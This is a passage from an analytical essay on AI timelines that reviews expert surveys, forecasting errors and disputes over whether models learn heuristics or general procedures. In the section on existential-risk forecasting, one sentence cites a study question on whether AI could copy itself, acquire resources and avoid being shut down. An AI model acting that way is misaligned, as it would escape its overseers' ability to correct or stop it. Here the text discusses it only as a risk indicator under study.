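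Reed also doubts that companies could simulate the missing practice. An automated researcher would need to know whether a simulated customer behaved like a real one, and some preferences show up only when people make choices in a real market. Reed compares this to spending weeks planning a strategy for a complicated board game and finding within minutes of starting that the other players have made the plan useless. In Reed's view, progress outside software would come from putting models to work across the economy, which takes time.

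This argument, like Narayanan's claim that AI must now learn by doing, depends partly on the heuristics view, because models with general procedures should need less practice in each new job. Reed replies that researchers couldn't develop a good method of learning on the job without a wide range of real problems to test it on. His reply is plausible, but AI companies already have millions of customers who bring them such problems, so they aren't confined to a sealed data centre like the one in the argument. The remaining disagreement is about how much practice a model needs and how quickly its developer can collect it.

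METR's findings don't refute Reed, because they concern well-specified tasks, where Reed expects fast progress. But Dwarkesh Patel, whom Reed cites as holding a version of the argument, has changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He says that progress on verifiable tasks, and what it implies for AI research, helped persuade him.

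Forecasters who take the acceleration seriously still disagree about its likely results. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent.

### What each view has to assume

Gains could be gradual or abrupt whether models learn heuristics or algorithms, though people often connect heuristics with gradual gains and algorithms with abrupt ones. If each task needs many heuristics at once, a model that learns them at a steady rate can still show a sharp rise in its score. A steady fall in how often a model slips can have the same effect.

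Similarly, a model could learn a thousand algorithms one after another, each abruptly, and still improve smoothly on a benchmark that tests them all. Predicting abrupt gains from heuristics or gradual gains from algorithms therefore requires further assumptions.

| Kind of change | What would make gains abrupt on the heuristics view | What would make gains gradual on the general-procedures view |
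|---|---|---|
| One skill | Tasks need many rules at once, and scores give no partial credit | The procedure becomes reliable slowly, or the test covers many procedures |
| General ability | Developers find a new approach, or add training for many subjects at once | Models acquire broadly useful procedures at different times |
| Pace of progress | Existing rules cover enough of AI research to speed it up | Experiments, computation or real-world practice limit each advance |

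The usual prediction that heuristics lead to gradual gains holds only if developers keep adding useful rules at a steady rate and the benchmark rewards each addition. The prediction that learning an algorithm leads to an abrupt gain holds only if the model learns it quickly, can execute it reliably soon afterwards, and had no other method that worked nearly as well. Whether models learn heuristics or algorithms, progress will accelerate only if each advance speeds up research more than using up easy ideas slows it down.

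## What expert surveys and past forecasts show

AI researchers have thought more than most people about what models learn, but most surveys of them ask only when AI will reach some level of ability. Very few ask respondents what they think models are learning, so readers usually have to infer how those beliefs affect the respondents' timelines.

### Whether current approaches are enough

The best-known exception is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in a March 2025 report (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people surveyed, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and about 20 percent were students. People usually cite the finding that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

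The survey question covered every current approach, not just language models, though the result is often shortened to the claim that three quarters of experts don't think language models will lead to AGI. The question didn't specify how much an approach could change and still count as current. Reasoning models were about six months old when the report appeared, and respondents might have disagreed about whether a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning was scaling up or something new. They might also have disagreed about giving a model a long-term memory, or a harness like the ones that raised scores on ARC-AGI-3.

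The question also didn't specify a date for AGI. Someone who thinks AI needs one more idea and expects a laboratory to find it in 2027 would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who expects AGI in 2100. The result is therefore good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling alone would be enough, but little evidence of when they expected AGI.

The 76 percent may also represent fewer people than it seems, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only about 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a physical body. If half of all respondents answered the questions on AGI, the 76 percent would be about 180 people, who may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

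AAAI also asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic AI, which is closer to the dispute about heuristics and algorithms. Symbolic systems follow explicit rules of logic or search, so they contain algorithms by design. About 62 percent of those who answered thought at least half. This fits the heuristics view, since people who think networks learn general procedures have less reason to add them by hand. But it's unclear how to calculate such a percentage for a network that writes its own programs or checks its proofs in Lean.

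### When experts expect AGI

In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT came out, the date was 2060.

AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Their forecast was 2116, 69 years later than their forecast for machines that could do every task. The two dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Quoting only one date can make the same researchers look like optimists or sceptics.

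The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of experts about once a month since mid-2025. Its 339 members are computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions.

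The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey in which the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the professionals. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date for it was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

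Assuming AGI arrives this century, experts think it is as likely as not to arrive by 2050. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.

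Over the previous nine months, the panel had slightly raised its forecast of AI's impact by 2040, rated on a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. All of these answers came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so the panel's views may now be quite different.

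The wording of one of the panel's first questions caused a more serious problem. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI could compress years of research into days, weeks or months and write novels good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Murphy and colleagues describe the experts' average answers, 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow, as the chance of each scenario. However, the question asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was sure progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25 percent for rapid progress.

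According to a reader's comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its report and the announcement after critics pointed out the error. The 23 percent is still useful as a measure of what experts think their colleagues will say, but it shouldn't be used as the probability of rapid progress.

### Whether beliefs about generality explain the disagreement

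Members of the panel disagree a great deal, and their professions don't explain why. When Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert, only 7.8 percent of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when about 5 percent would be expected to by chance. Economists weren't consistently more sceptical than people who work at AI companies. The public differed more from the experts, expecting less progress in 71 percent of forecasts.

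About 51 percent of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other 49 percent came from each expert's uncertainty. So even if different beliefs about what models learn explained all of the disagreement, settling that question might remove only about half of the variation. It could remove more if individual experts are also unsure what models learn.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes one question close to whether AI models learn heuristics or algorithms. In August and September 2025, 277 experts predicted what share of the panel would agree at the end of 2030 that each of seven weaknesses was still a serious limitation of the best AI systems.

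| Possible limitation | Median prediction | Middle half of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging its own thinking and continuing to learn | 55% | 30–70% |
| Generalising | 50% | 25–60% |
| Robotics and physical tasks | 50% | 30–75% |
| Making things up | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding | 30% | 20–57% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

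The Institute used "limited generalisation" to mean that models "perform badly in tasks they have not been trained on" and that the quality of human-written data limits their creativity. The first part is close to the heuristics view. The 50 percent figure means the median expert expected the panel to be evenly split, which is some evidence that the dispute was far from over in 2025. But this question, like the one about rapid progress, asked experts to predict their colleagues' opinions rather than give their own.

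In their written reasons, people who expected few panel members to call generalisation a serious problem often mentioned transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another. Those who expected many to tended to think the problem was inherent in the models' design.

In the same survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. People with low forecasts frequently argued that language models couldn't do this at all. One wrote that a "pattern matching paradigm" doesn't extend to the deep creativity required. Most people with high forecasts thought gradual improvements to language models would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean.

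This is good evidence that some experts reason from what models learn to what they will achieve. It doesn't show how much of the gap between high and low forecasts comes from different beliefs about what models learn. Many people with low forecasts also pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and they might have given the same number without any theory about language models. People can also settle on a number before finding reasons for it.

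The Institute could check this link, because the same experts answered both questions. If those who expected generalisation to remain a problem also gave lower odds on the Millennium problems, that would be good evidence for it. But Murphy and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they still planned to study what drives experts' disagreements.

An earlier study by the Institute did look for the sources of a disagreement about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. It brought together 22 people in two groups. The worried group's estimate was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Together they searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants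 expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

That question is about what AI can do rather than how it does it, and the study covered risk rather than timelines, so its results don't show whether beliefs about generalisation matter much to capability forecasts. They do suggest that people can disagree enormously about the distant future without disagreeing much about any single thing they could observe in the next few years.

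The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey designed around one mechanism, AI speeding up AI research. To learn how beliefs about generality affect timelines, a survey could ask each expert for two dates, one assuming that models learn general procedures and one assuming that they don't. If most experts gave nearly the same date twice, their disagreements about timelines would have to come from something other than their beliefs about generality.

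### Forecasts that were too slow

The panel's median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. That forecast was tested about 14 months after the survey closed, when Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

The forecasts were a little less wrong than they look. A tenth of the experts had given a chance of about 45 percent or more, and events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen. The question also required a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. Many people who gave low forecasts noted that the institute's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, which they thought almost ruled out 2027. An expert could therefore have thought a proof in 2026 quite likely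 and still given a low forecast.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, did no better. According to Mowshowitz, their forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was around 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. However, many people on the site don't update their forecasts. Suppose 30 of 100 forecasters had moved to 2028 after OpenAI's October papers, while the other 70 had last looked a year earlier and still said 2035 or later. The median would be 2035 or later, although everyone who was paying attention expected a proof in 2028. Mowshowitz suspects the real forecast was somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026.

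AI models can make the same mistake. When someone asked Claude for the chance of such a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". It later acknowledged that its biggest error was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. After the announcement, the price on a prediction market went from implying a 5 percent chance that someone would settle it before 2028 to implying a chance of more than 50 percent, in about a week. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low but called the jump an overreaction.

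Forecasts of time horizons have also gone out of date quickly. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the longest task that any model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours. The experts had predicted roughly one doubling in eight months, and most of that increase came in less than three weeks. Part of the jump came from the timing of one release, but models still had more than seven months to pass the forecast.

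In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who knows METR's measurements well, predicted that by the end of the year the best AI agents would complete software tasks that take a person 24 hours about half the time. Her range for the task length was about 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 by the end of the year. After METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra decided that she had again underestimated AI. Her reason, given in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), was that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

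Cotra's new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours, partly because very long projects may be easier to divide than shorter ones. An hour of debugging is hard to split usefully among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project usually has parts that different people can work on, and most projects that take years are collections of shorter ones. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the others, and together they might make progress on projects of almost any size. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

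It isn't clear whether Cotra's revised forecast was better than her January one. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it comes from harder tasks. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached nearly 70 hours by November. The choice of tasks may explain the difference between 27 and 70 hours.

### Forecasts that were too fast

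Confident predictions of rapid progress have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Nine years later, hospitals still employed radiologists, with no sign that this would soon change. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. One expert on the Institute's panel later said that this prediction had failed badly.

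Murphy and colleagues list several other predictions by company leaders. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any individual's intelligence by the end of 2025. In October 2025 the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index, so Musk was wrong on any ordinary reading. Some of the other predictions can't be judged yet. In August 2025 Musk agreed with a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, but the panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2 percent by then.

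These failures don't cancel out the forecasts that were too slow, because carefully designed surveys are a fairer test than company leaders' predictions. Leaders have commercial reasons to make bold predictions, and people remember the most extreme ones. Several of the surveys predicted slower progress than occurred. Murphy and colleagues note that in 2022, before ChatGPT, the Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AI in 2025, and both groups significantly underestimated it.

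Forecasting errors also follow a rough pattern. Many of the forecasts that underestimated progress were about mathematics and software, where a computer can check the result, while many that overestimated it were about whole jobs. The heuristics view would explain this pattern, but so would slow adoption of very general models. Hinton's prediction could have failed for either reason, since reading scans is only part of what radiologists do, and hospitals would need more than an accurate program before they laid off radiologists.

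### Whether success on technical trends carries over

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has some of the shortest timelines of any group that publishes a detailed model. In the version released in December 2025, the group extends the growth in time horizons for coding until AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company, then estimates how quickly AI will acquire the judgement to choose good experiments. The forecast therefore depends on progress on measurable coding tasks carrying over to a real company's work, and on research judgement improving as well. It doesn't require early systems to be good at law or medicine, because AI that had automated AI research could help develop those abilities later.

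Kokotajlo gives better than even odds that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while the panel's median forecast is 2050. His standard is higher than the panel's, so definitions don't explain the gap. The panel answered before the autumn results, which may explain part of it. Much of the rest probably comes from disagreement over whether AI can automate AI research and how much this would speed up progress.

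Even forecasters who have been right about AI capabilities may have less of an advantage from now on. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that they earned their reputations when the main question was how capable AI would become, which they could predict well by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs and believing the results, however strange. Nardo expects politics, international relations, the economy and culture to increasingly determine what happens, and extending a trend line can't predict events such as whether the US and China will negotiate.

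Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. It also gave a good estimate of how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. But it greatly overestimated the surge in AI propaganda and wrongly predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological versions. *AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario, shows a similar pattern. Nardo judges its technical forecasts to be roughly on track, but it also predicted that China would centralise its AI companies and their computing power by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

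This is a fair warning, but the evidence is thin. Both scenarios involve the same forecaster, and the line between technical and other predictions isn't as clear as Nardo suggests. One of the successful predictions was about the economy: that by 2023 AI revenue would be high enough to pay for training runs costing more than $100 million. One of the failed predictions was that AI would change people's political opinions, which depends partly on how persuasive the models are.

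Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* is less precise than the earlier scenario, although a team spent months on it and it looked only two years ahead instead of five. Nardo takes this as a sign that the future is getting harder to predict, but the team may instead have become more careful about its uncertainty. The 2021 scenario described a single future, whereas *AI 2027* comes with wide ranges of dates and different outcomes depending on whether AI companies coordinate their pace. According to Nardo, the political response is an outside input to the project's models. If a government ordered companies to stop large training runs, the dates in such a model could be wrong by years, even if its description of the technology were correct.
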